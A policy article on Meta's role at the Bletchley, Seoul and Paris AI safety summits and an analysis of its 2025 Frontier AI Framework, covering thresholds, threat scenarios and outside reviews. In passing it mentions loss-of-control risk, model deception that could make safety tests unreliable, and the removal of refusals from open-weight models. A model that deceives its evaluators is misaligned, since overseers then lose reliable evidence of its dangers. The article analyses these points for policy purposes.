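# Meta at the AI safety summits: Bletchley Park, Seoul and the Frontier AI Framework

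## Clegg and LeCun at the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, builds a family of AI models called Llama. It has taken part in the international AI safety summits since the first, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had warned in public that advanced AI might one day threaten humanity, and their companies kept their best models on their own servers. Meta, by contrast, gave its models away, and the two senior people it sent to the summit thought much of the alarm was misplaced. Meta still published a safety policy at the government's request that week and joined an agreement on government testing of new models.

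### The summit and Meta's stake in it

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to the event, describes its subject as frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones then available. Ministers gave priority to the risks of misuse, for example by someone who uses a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. They thought other international bodies were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and mass automation. They wanted the roughly 100 participants to reach a shared understanding of the risks and discuss what individual companies should do about them.

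The programme was wider than that. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken a week later, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, also counted bias, election interference and misinformation as safety matters. One of the first day's eight roundtables dealt with AI's effects on society. The 28 countries present signed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, which Clifford described as a communiqué that created no formal obligations.

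Meta's stake came from the way it released models. A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. OpenAI kept the weights of its leading model private and sold access to it, so it could monitor how people used the model, refuse some requests and withdraw it if necessary. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by training away its refusals. Meta had released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. Most people in the debate loosely called this "open source", although Llama 2 came under a bespoke commercial licence with a list of prohibited uses, as Meta (2023) explained in its written submission to the summit.

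Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had explained the attraction of open models to a US Senate committee that September. LeCun (2023) argued in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* that an open model on which others build creates an industry standard, much as the early internet did, whereas otherwise dozens of companies would each build their own. He presented this as a public benefit, and it may well be one, but it also benefits the company whose model becomes the standard, particularly if that company earns its money from advertising and loses little revenue by releasing weights. Any rule that made developers control their models after release would have affected Meta before its rivals. But LeCun, who has since left Meta, later described weekly leadership debates over whether to open Llama 2, according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

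LeCun attended the summit with Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin recalled Meta pressing the optimists' case "in force", with LeCun covering the science and Clegg covering politics and regulation. Little else is public about what the two men said inside, because the roundtables were closed and the chairs' summaries name no speakers. The arguments below date from the months before the summit and, in Clegg's case, from a radio interview on its first morning.

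### Clegg: panics, elections and "use cases"

Clegg had made the core of his argument when Llama 2 came out. He told the BBC that warnings of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, mostly concerned models that did not yet exist. He said the models Meta was releasing were "quite stupid" and worked by guessing the next word (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*).

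Just before the summit, Clegg told a London audience that radio, the bicycle, video games and the internet had all caused moral panics. He said people had predicted ten years earlier that truck drivers would be gone by 2023, but the US had a shortage of them. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to*, also reports that he complained of a "Dutch auction" in which critics competed to offer the most outlandish theory.

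A record of false alarms is a reason to discount alarm in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular technology, since the alarm about bicycles was wrong because of facts specific to bicycles. Clegg's July point was stronger, and the summit largely accepted it. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out from future models. Participants still disagreed about how much to do in advance, and Clifford's figures count against Clegg on that question. The government expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024 as OpenAI had reportedly spent on GPT-4, its leading model, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

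Clegg sounded more conciliatory on the morning the summit opened. *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (LBC News, 2023) reported a second BBC interview, in which he called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" and asked industry and government to cooperate "right now" on AI in the following year's elections. He feared that futuristic speculation would crowd out such "proximate challenges".

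Martin saw a precedent for this worry in cyber security, where governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and neglected the faulty software behind everyday data theft. At Bletchley, longer-term risks seem to have crowded out immediate ones only modestly. At one roundtable, officials showed a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user's messages hinted at a working-class background. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, publicly agreed with Clegg about elections, adding only that the government also had to keep longer-term risks in mind.

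Clegg proposed regulating the "use cases" of AI rather than the technology itself. The law would then apply mainly to what people do with a model, such as faking a candidate's voice, and much less to those who build or release one. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* compared the industry's version of this approach to letting anyone buy a hammer and prosecuting those who use one for assault. Peter Cihon of GitHub, the code-hosting company, made a similar argument at a fringe event that week. According to a Politico bulletin that OpenUK (2023) reposted, he wanted close scrutiny of high-risk uses whether the model was open or proprietary, and asked what extra risk open release creates.

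This approach suits limited harms whose perpetrators the police can find. It is weakest against the danger the summit put first. If a model gives somebody real help with a biological weapon, prosecution comes too late, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published. The roundtable on unpredictable advances made the same point about recalling open models, while granting that they help transparency and research.

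### LeCun: four claims and their answers

LeCun's argument was harsher and included several claims that can be judged separately. He told the Financial Times in October that current models did not understand the world and could neither plan nor really reason. A 17-year-old could learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, he argued, but no car could teach itself to do the same. He considered debate about existential risk premature until somebody had a design that could rival a cat at learning, and he compared regulating leading models at that stage to regulating jet airliners in 1925. He expected machines to overtake people in most domains eventually, but thought they would stay under control because intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, citing Albert Einstein as evidence.

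This was a defensible description of the models of 2023, but it has since become dated. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control also judged that those systems generally failed at planning towards a goal over time, but they expected later ones to improve. They worried, too, about systems that might consider actions their developers had never intended. A system could do this without any desire to dominate, so the Einstein example does not address the problem.

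Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different answer in a CNBC interview, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He separated the risks into near-term harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very capable systems controllable. He said work on the long-term problem had to start early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". The airliner comparison depends on regulators having time to act between the first workable design and its widespread use, which Hassabis was not willing to assume.

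Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, had moved furthest from his views. Bengio wrote that he had grown steadily more apprehensive over a year in which ChatGPT and similar models advanced rapidly. VentureBeat reported that the two, with 22 other experts, had just proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

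LeCun's second claim was that regulating research and development would end in regulatory capture, in which the largest firms shape regulation to suit themselves. The Decoder, summarising the same October interview, reported that he blamed the demand for rules on a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trusted only themselves to build AI safely. The mechanism is plausible enough, since testing and licensing burden small developers more than large ones, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot answer for everything later users do with it. Still, the British government in November 2023 was a poor example of capture in progress. Dowden told Politico that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way".

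LeCun directed the third claim at specific people. In a post on X the weekend before the summit, he wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying", as quoted by Futurism. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. The company did have influence, since it was closely advising the British government on its approach to AI. But Meta had influence too. Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, put its case, and the serving deputy prime minister agreed with part of it on the radio.

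Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had gone further than LeCun and said that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun responded, in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight after one said* (2023), that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to lock up AI research to protect their business. This was a much milder charge, about consequences and no longer about motives. LeCun also conceded, in a post that VentureBeat quoted, that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" about existential risk, though he thought they were wrong.

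His last claim was that closed AI concentrates power. If the "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI", most of them on the American West Coast or in China. LeCun, Ng and about 150 others signed a statement from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that called open AI "an antidote, not a poison", according to an AI Business article that OpenUK (2023) also reposted. Others took up this argument more than the rest of his case. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who attended the roundtables, compared the arguments for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, but she also said that a ban would hand all the power to the big companies. Open release only partly addresses this concentration, however. Clifford pointed out that training a leading model might soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which very few firms could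 afford. Open weights let many more people use such a model, but the company that paid for it still decides what to train and whether to release it, and Meta was one of the few that could afford to.

Even if LeCun was right about his rivals' motives, the risk could still be real, since a company can profit from a rule against a genuine danger. Commercial motive also does not explain the position of Hinton, who had given up his job at Google. If motive did discredit an argument, it would discredit Meta's too, because Meta stood to lose more than its competitors from limits on open release. The claims about entrenchment and concentration are still good reasons to write rules carefully, but they do not establish how large the danger is.

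### What Meta agreed to

As part of a non-binding exercise before the summit, the UK government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists these areas, which range from "responsible capability scaling", a plan for managing risk as models grow more powerful, to controls on training data.

Meta's submission covered testing in the most detail. Employees, contractors and outside firms had attacked Llama 2 to find its weaknesses. Tests of whether Meta's models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons had yielded only "marginal" findings, which Meta said it had mitigated. The company had also entered Llama 2 in a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 people probed models from several developers. It promised to protect the weights of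 unreleased frontier models as it would its most valuable trade secrets.

Meta's other answers gave little detail. On capability scaling, it described past work and the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July, but named no level of danger at which it would withhold a model. It acknowledged elsewhere that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but did not say how it would decide which ones were unsuitable. Its entire answer on monitoring for misuse after release was "See response above", which referred to its channels for reporting bugs, risky outputs and breaches of the licence.

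The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published a quick assessment of six companies' policies, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen researchers compared each policy with 42 practices that the government had recommended. They gave a practice two points if the policy met it, one if it possibly did and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

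| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost marks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling (policy still in preparation) |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling (relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy) |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling (policy not yet published) |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights; preventing and monitoring misuse |

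Meta came last, with about 40 points to Google DeepMind's 63. The scores reflect what companies wrote rather than what they did, and both of Meta's weak areas favour developers that do not release their model weights, so the 48% is partly a mark against open release itself. But Meta could also have written more about misuse than the three words it did, since the government's own guidance acknowledged that open developers could act against it, for instance by enforcing their licences. Meta's good marks for research into AI risks also deserve some caution, because all six companies met the practice of conducting safety research and the reviewers suspected that the wording was too vague.

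The testing agreement came on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that included Meta recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for national security, safety and societal risks. The text contains few explicit requirements for companies. Clifford described a stronger commitment to MPs, saying that developers had agreed to work with governments on testing for the most extreme risks before they released their next models. He said that all nine companies invited had signed up, and that in theory any of them could "walk away from it tomorrow".

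The agreement meant more demanding tests for Meta than for a company that offers only a chatbot. Clifford explained that governments needed access to a model in whatever form the public would get it, so they would have to test an open model in full and also test retraining for any model that users could retrain. He also listed open source first among the questions the summit had left unsettled. Meta first committed to setting out the risks that would stop a release when it signed the Seoul commitments the following May.

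## From the Seoul commitments to Meta's Frontier AI Framework, 2024 to February 2025

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second summit, which opened on 21 May 2024. That day Meta and 15 other companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying and addressing severe risks from its models, by the next summit, in France. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. Meta published its framework a week before that summit, as a new head of policy was taking over at the company and governments were losing interest in regulating AI.

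### What Meta signed in Seoul

The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered commitments. Companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before they deploy it (I), and to keep investing in their ability to do so (V). They agreed to assign internal roles and resources (VI) and to publish how they carry out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information (VII). They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their work (VIII).

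Commitments II to IV set limits on building and releasing models. Under II, a company sets thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It has to explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. It should also take input from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate". Under III, it describes how it will keep risk within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour and protecting unreleased weights.

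Under Commitment IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may develop or deploy it further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Meta had made no such promise at Bletchley. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that sets them very high could keep its promise and rarely have to stop anything. The only real constraint on this is a sentence near the end of the text, which says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold but does not specify who should be able to do so.

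The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) collected reactions from signatories and observers. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Clegg, speaking for Meta, talked about the release of Llama 3 since Bletchley, new safety tools for developers who used it, and "democratizing access" to the technology. He did not mention thresholds or halting models, but he hoped for "continued streamlining of international initiatives" before the next summit.

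### From Clegg to Kaplan, and on to Paris

Clegg announced on 2 January 2025 that he was leaving Meta. According to LBC's *Clegg leaves Meta role as Republican promoted ahead of Trump presidency* (2025), his successor was Joel Kaplan, who had been a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House before joining Facebook in 2011 and becoming Clegg's deputy. Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg to Exit; Kaplan Promoted to Global Affairs Chief* (2025) noted Kaplan's "staunch Republican ties" and the approach of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Kroet (2025), in *Nick Clegg to step down as Meta's global affairs chief*, thought the promotion could be a bid for closer relations with the new administration. Clegg planned to spend several months handing over, so it is hard to know how much either man shaped the Frontier AI Framework, which Meta published on 3 February.

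In its announcement, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta presented the framework as fulfilling its Seoul promise. It also argued for open source, which it called "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology, economic growth and national security. In 2023, LeCun had defended open models mainly as protection against a few companies controlling AI. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* contrasted the framework with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's wish to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, openly available to everyone.

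The next day Kaplan spoke at a Meta event in Brussels. The European Commission had asked independent experts to draft a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code covered several of the same subjects as the Seoul commitments, including how to assess and mitigate large-scale risks. Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, reports that Kaplan said Meta would not sign the current draft because it added rules that went beyond the Act and were "frankly, unworkable". Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025) summarises his message as calling on the EU to drop its "overbearing approach" and adopt open-source AI. Meta was willing to write its own document about how it managed severe risks, which it could revise itself, but it objected to this code,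 which was tied to a law.

The Paris summit followed on 10 and 11 February. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety towards investment and AI adoption. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told delegates that the biggest risk could be "missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first author of the Cambridge review that had put Meta last in 2023, attended and recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had to present company safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around the city. The frameworks therefore received little official attention at the summit that had been their deadline.

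LeCun was Meta's most visible representative in Paris. At a science conference just before the summit, he called for open-source development of AI assistants so that the whole world could take part, according to an AFP report in the International Business Times. heise online's *Meta's head of AI* quotes him as saying at the summit that "governments should support open source AI". He also told guests at an anniversary party for FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, that people who expected AGI soon were wrong, and that the future of AI would not be generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. He may have been right about the long run, but the dangers Meta's framework covers do not depend on AGI, because a model could help someone attack a computer network without being able to do most of what a person can.

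### How the framework works

In its framework, Meta (2025) started from the harms it wanted to prevent, which it called catastrophic outcomes, and worked back to the ways a model might contribute to them. Some other developers set their thresholds by what tasks a model can do. Meta reasoned that the same ability can serve good and bad purposes, and that the list of harms worth preventing changes more slowly than the technology.

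A harm has to meet four criteria to be included:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to the harm and simulate at least one part of it.
- Catastrophic: the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently cause the harm at that scale, with that type of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects at once, or could not feasibly repair them.

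These criteria limit the framework to dangers that Meta can test for, and exclude some that could be very serious, such as harms that build up slowly or that nobody yet knows how to simulate. The framework has no outcome for loss of control, one of the two dangers that the Bletchley summit prioritized, although Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control in 2026. The 2025 text mentions deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable. It also omits nuclear weapons, which Meta had reported testing for in 2023.

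Of the six remaining outcomes, three are cyber outcomes, namely an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The scams seem an odd fit for the fourth criterion, since fraud losses usually accumulate over time and a bank or government can sometimes reimburse them. The other three outcomes are chemical and biological. One covers low- and moderately skilled people obtaining known weapons of medium impact. The other two cover highly skilled groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons, either equivalent to known agents or with new properties.

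For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of the path to the harm, such as a small group carrying out difficult laboratory work. Meta then listed the enabling capabilities a model would need for each scenario to succeed. It published examples of these capabilities but held back the detailed steps because it was still working out how to balance openness against security.

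Before training begins, staff compare the planned model with existing models from Meta and other companies, and pick a "reference class" of similar models to track its progress against. If they expect the model to go well beyond the current frontier, they hold an exercise to look for new threats. Once training is under way, they test an early version for the enabling capabilities. If it has them, they investigate whether it could carry out a whole threat scenario; otherwise, training continues and they keep monitoring the model.

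Those later tests can include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful results out of the model, and uplift studies. Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task compared with existing tools. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and a control group only what is already available, including textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta also promised to account for software an attacker might add to make the model more capable, and for how it planned to release the model.

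Reviewers then consider the risk that remains after mitigation, and a leadership team makes the decision. It can ask for more tests or information, require further mitigations, or approve the release. This list of options does not include an outright refusal, which has to come from the thresholds:

| Threshold | What Meta finds | Response | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts; protection against theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
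| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team; protection against theft |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results | Depends on the form of release |

The critical threshold depends largely on whether a model "uniquely" enables a threat scenario. The framework's glossary defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". A model meets the threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

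### An example: finding unknown flaws in software

Suppose Meta trains a model that is very good at programming and plans to publish its weights. The relevant outcome is Cyber 2, in which an attacker automatically finds critical "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that defenders do not yet know about, in popular, well-protected software and reliably exploits them before they can be found and patched. To fit the threat scenario, the model would have to find and exploit flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, on average, and do so quickly or for much less than the black market charges.

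Meta's testers first check whether an early version of a model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real codebases. If it finds only simple mistakes, training continues. If it does well, they test the full scenario, with any extra tools a real attacker would probably use.

If the finished model hardly improves on the tools people already have, its risk is moderate and Meta can publish it. If it helps skilled attackers find flaws much faster, but they still have to write the working attacks themselves, it gives significant uplift without enabling the scenario, so its risk is high and Meta should not release it. If it finds and exploits the flaws on its own, when nothing else available could, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, the risk is critical and development has to stop.

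The framework is not entirely clear about when mitigation counts in deciding whether a model is critical. In one passage, a model is critical as soon as it would uniquely enable a scenario, while in the table it is critical only if Meta also cannot mitigate the risk. In either case, Meta aims to reduce the risk to moderate. It might train the model to refuse requests for attacks, filter user requests, block access from certain countries or release the model in stages. A staged release could give software makers time to find and fix flaws in their own products before the wider release.

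Most of these measures work better on a model that Meta runs itself, because users of open weights can remove them. Since the framework ties the critical threshold to the "proposed deployment context", the programming model could be critical as an open release and moderate as a closely monitored service. The framework sensibly treats the form of release as part of the risk. A proper test of an open release therefore has to include an attempt to remove the safeguards, but the framework never states this requirement.

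Meta can also move a model out of the critical level without changing the model. Each threat scenario covers only part of the path to an outcome, so Meta pauses development and looks for other obstacles that would still stop an attacker. For example, the programming model's attacks might work on test machines but often fail on the many versions of the software that people run. This would be an obstacle because Cyber 2 requires reliable exploitation. Meta would write a new threat scenario about overcoming it, add that scenario to the framework and test the model again. If the model could not overcome the obstacle, Meta could move it from critical to high and continue developing it, but still could not release it.

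This rule makes sense because a company should not have to abandon a model over a danger that turns out to be blocked. But Meta would be revising its test just after a model had failed it, when it had the most to gain from a lenient answer. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to approve the change. The Seoul text offers some protection, because signatories agreed to explain changes of approach publicly. If Meta found no further barrier, it would have to keep development on hold until it had adequate mitigations.

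The result could be different if a rival's model could already do the same thing. Attackers could use the rival's model, so the scenario would occur without Meta's model, which would not be uniquely enabling. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, found it unclear how to interpret "uniquely" in such a case. The high threshold does not obviously apply either, because it covers only models that do not enable any threat scenario. An uplift study might settle the matter in favour of release, since the control group would also have the rival's model and Meta's might add very little. Meta could also remove Cyber 2 from the framework on the grounds that the outcome was no longer net new.

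Meta's approach makes some sense, because withholding a model achieves little if anyone can already download another that does the same damage. But the framework does not specify how available the rival model must be. If a rival offers its model only through a service that refuses dangerous requests and bans people who make them, an open model with the same abilities would still help an attacker a great deal. A careful uplift study should show this if the control group faces the same restrictions. If other developers adopted the same test, the least cautious among them could also lower the standard for everyone else.

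### The framework against the commitments

Meta did most of what it had promised in Seoul. It published its framework on time, named thresholds, explained how it had set them and attached a response to each. It also gave threat scenarios as the specific examples the commitments call for, and promised to halt development if it could not make a critical model safe. By late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from only ten of the original 16 signatories. Mistral, the leading French developer, had not published one.

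Meta's framework matches the Seoul commitments least well on the requirement that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Meta set no fixed numerical measure of "significant uplift" or of "sufficient performance" on the enabling capabilities, arguing that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough. This was a fair point in early 2025, and an arbitrary number could have given false confidence. But without a fixed measure, the result depends on the judgement of Meta's experts and senior managers, and an outsider who disagreed would have little to check, particularly as Meta withheld the full scenarios.

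For any model below the critical threshold, Meta would weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release it, although it admitted that both were hard to measure. High-risk models fall below that threshold, yet the framework rules out releasing them externally. Presumably the ban takes precedence, and benefits affect only how Meta develops high-risk models and what it does with moderate-risk ones. The framework would be stronger if this were explicit.

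It is also unclear whether Meta could put a high-risk model into its own products, such as WhatsApp or Instagram. The glossary classes this as a "closed deployment", separate from giving the model to outsiders, so a ban on external release might not cover it. But the access rule limits such a model to a core research team, which suggests that Meta could not use it in these products.

Meta promised to protect critical-risk models from theft only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The feasibility limit is reasonable, since no company can guarantee that it will keep out a determined government, but the commercial limit is harder to defend for the most dangerous models Meta might build. Strangely, the entry for high-risk models has neither limit.

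The framework also provides for little outside scrutiny. Meta said it would involve external experts "where appropriate" and that open release allows anyone to examine its models, but that examination comes after Meta has decided to release them. Meta assigned no outside body to check whether it followed the framework. The Seoul text permits this, because it only required companies to explain what role, if any, outsiders played.

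It is not entirely clear which models the framework covers. The Seoul commitments apply to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The framework's introduction uses the same words, but its glossary defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. Under the glossary's definition, a new Llama that only equalled the best model then available would fall outside the framework, even if Meta planned to publish its weights.

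## What outside reviewers found in the 2025 framework

The first reviewers of the Frontier AI Framework were glad Meta had written one but found problems in its wording. Over the next year or so, two nonprofits graded it against other companies' policies. They ranked Meta quite differently, but both approved that the framework started from specific harms and thought it said too little about who would make decisions.

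### The first reactions

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, responded within days. It called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession" after the company's long public campaign for open source. It also credited Meta with considering both state and non-state attackers, since other companies often looked only at geopolitical rivals.

The Center's main complaint about scope was that the framework dealt only with misuse. Experts expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to be a major trend of 2025, and the Center found it strange that Meta had not considered how agents might lead to a catastrophe. It also objected that a model exceeded a threshold only if it had all the enabling capabilities for a threat scenario, so a model that helped with a single important step would escape some mitigations.

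This second objection is only partly right, because the high-risk threshold covers models that give significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario. But the order of Meta's tests gives the objection some support, since a model that lacks one of the enabling capabilities might never reach the uplift study that would show it is high-risk.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, was more sceptical. In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stein-Perlman understood Meta to be mainly promising not to release the weights of a dangerous model and to make any version it ran on its own servers reasonably hard to misuse. The thresholds for cyber attacks seemed very high to Stein-Perlman, who also thought Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development. It could plan a narrower form of deployment, or point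 out that very aggressive safeguards would make the model safe, even if they made it much less useful.

This flexibility has some justification, since the form of release affects how dangerous a model is. But it means the framework's strongest promise, to halt development, would rarely apply.

A reader who replied to *Meta Frontier AI Framework* on LessWrong, another forum where people discuss AI risk, thought the commitment was stronger than expected but questioned whether "high" and "critical" risk differed. Meta's "net new" criterion excludes harms that the same attackers could already cause at the same scale and cost. Attackers can already make biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks in the United States showed, so a model might only make the work cheaper or faster. Yet any saving puts an attack within reach of someone who previously couldn't afford it. On this reading, the model has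 "uniquely enabled" the attack at that budget, so every high-risk model would also count as critical.

The objection goes a little too far, because Meta does not have to consider every possible budget. It writes its threat scenarios in advance, and some include a fairly clear limit. The one for software flaws describes work that would take human experts a month or more, so a model that saved them a few days would give some uplift without completing the scenario. Others are much looser, such as the one for attacks on corporate networks, which refers to a cost "significantly less" than black-market prices or to "a short amount of time". This leaves Meta to decide where high risk ends and critical risk begins. That decision would not affect the release of weights, which Meta rules out at both levels, but it would determine whether Meta could keep developing the model.

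### The dispute over "uniquely enable"

The phrase "uniquely enable" drew the most persistent criticism because it requires comparing a model with what already exists. The Center for AI Policy was unsure how to account for rival models, and it also asked whether a model would count if a small group of human experts could design the same biological weapon without it.

A model's measured risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose that 10% of the people in a study can complete a dangerous laboratory task with textbooks and the internet, and 40% can do so with a new Meta model. The uplift is 30 percentage points. If a competitor has already released a model that lets 38% succeed, the Meta model adds only two points, even though its abilities are the same.

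Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticised Meta for defining risk relative to existing capabilities rather than by absolute harm. They found similar provisions elsewhere, including in Anthropic's policy at the time, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. But Anthropic also promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta built the comparison into its risk threshold, so it could rely on a competitor's release without any such acknowledgement.

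The best argument for Meta's test is that a decision about whether to release a model can affect only the harm that the release would add. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a good reason to take competitors into account, but a less convincing reason to call the model itself less dangerous, particularly if several companies are making the same calculation and each relies on the others' releases to justify its own.

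Meta's defence does not quite answer the criticism. In the framework, Meta said that starting from outcomes avoided "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, made a related argument in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It said that testing how far a model would help an attacker complete a set scenario links the model to the eventual harm.

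Both arguments support judging models by the harm they could lead to, but neither depends on the word "uniquely". Meta could have asked whether its model would enable a scenario, regardless of what other models could do, and then treated a competitor's release as a separate reason for going ahead. Outsiders could then have seen how dangerous Meta thought the model was and why the company released it anyway.

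### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks. It published an earlier set of ratings in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Their fuller study covers the safety frameworks of 12 companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

They scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion could earn anything from 0%, if the company did not mention it, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The criteria had different weights, but the four dimensions into which they fell counted equally:

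| Dimension | Meta | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: finding risks and working out how they could cause harm | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment: safeguards, security and monitoring | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance: responsibility, oversight and transparency | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
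| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Meta came fourth, a considerable improvement on its last place in the 2023 Cambridge review. All the scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a particular harm. This was the highest score, ahead of xAI's 31%, and only these two companies published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Meta lost marks for withholding the steps within each scenario. The researchers also wanted a more precise method, such as a fault tree, which is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes.

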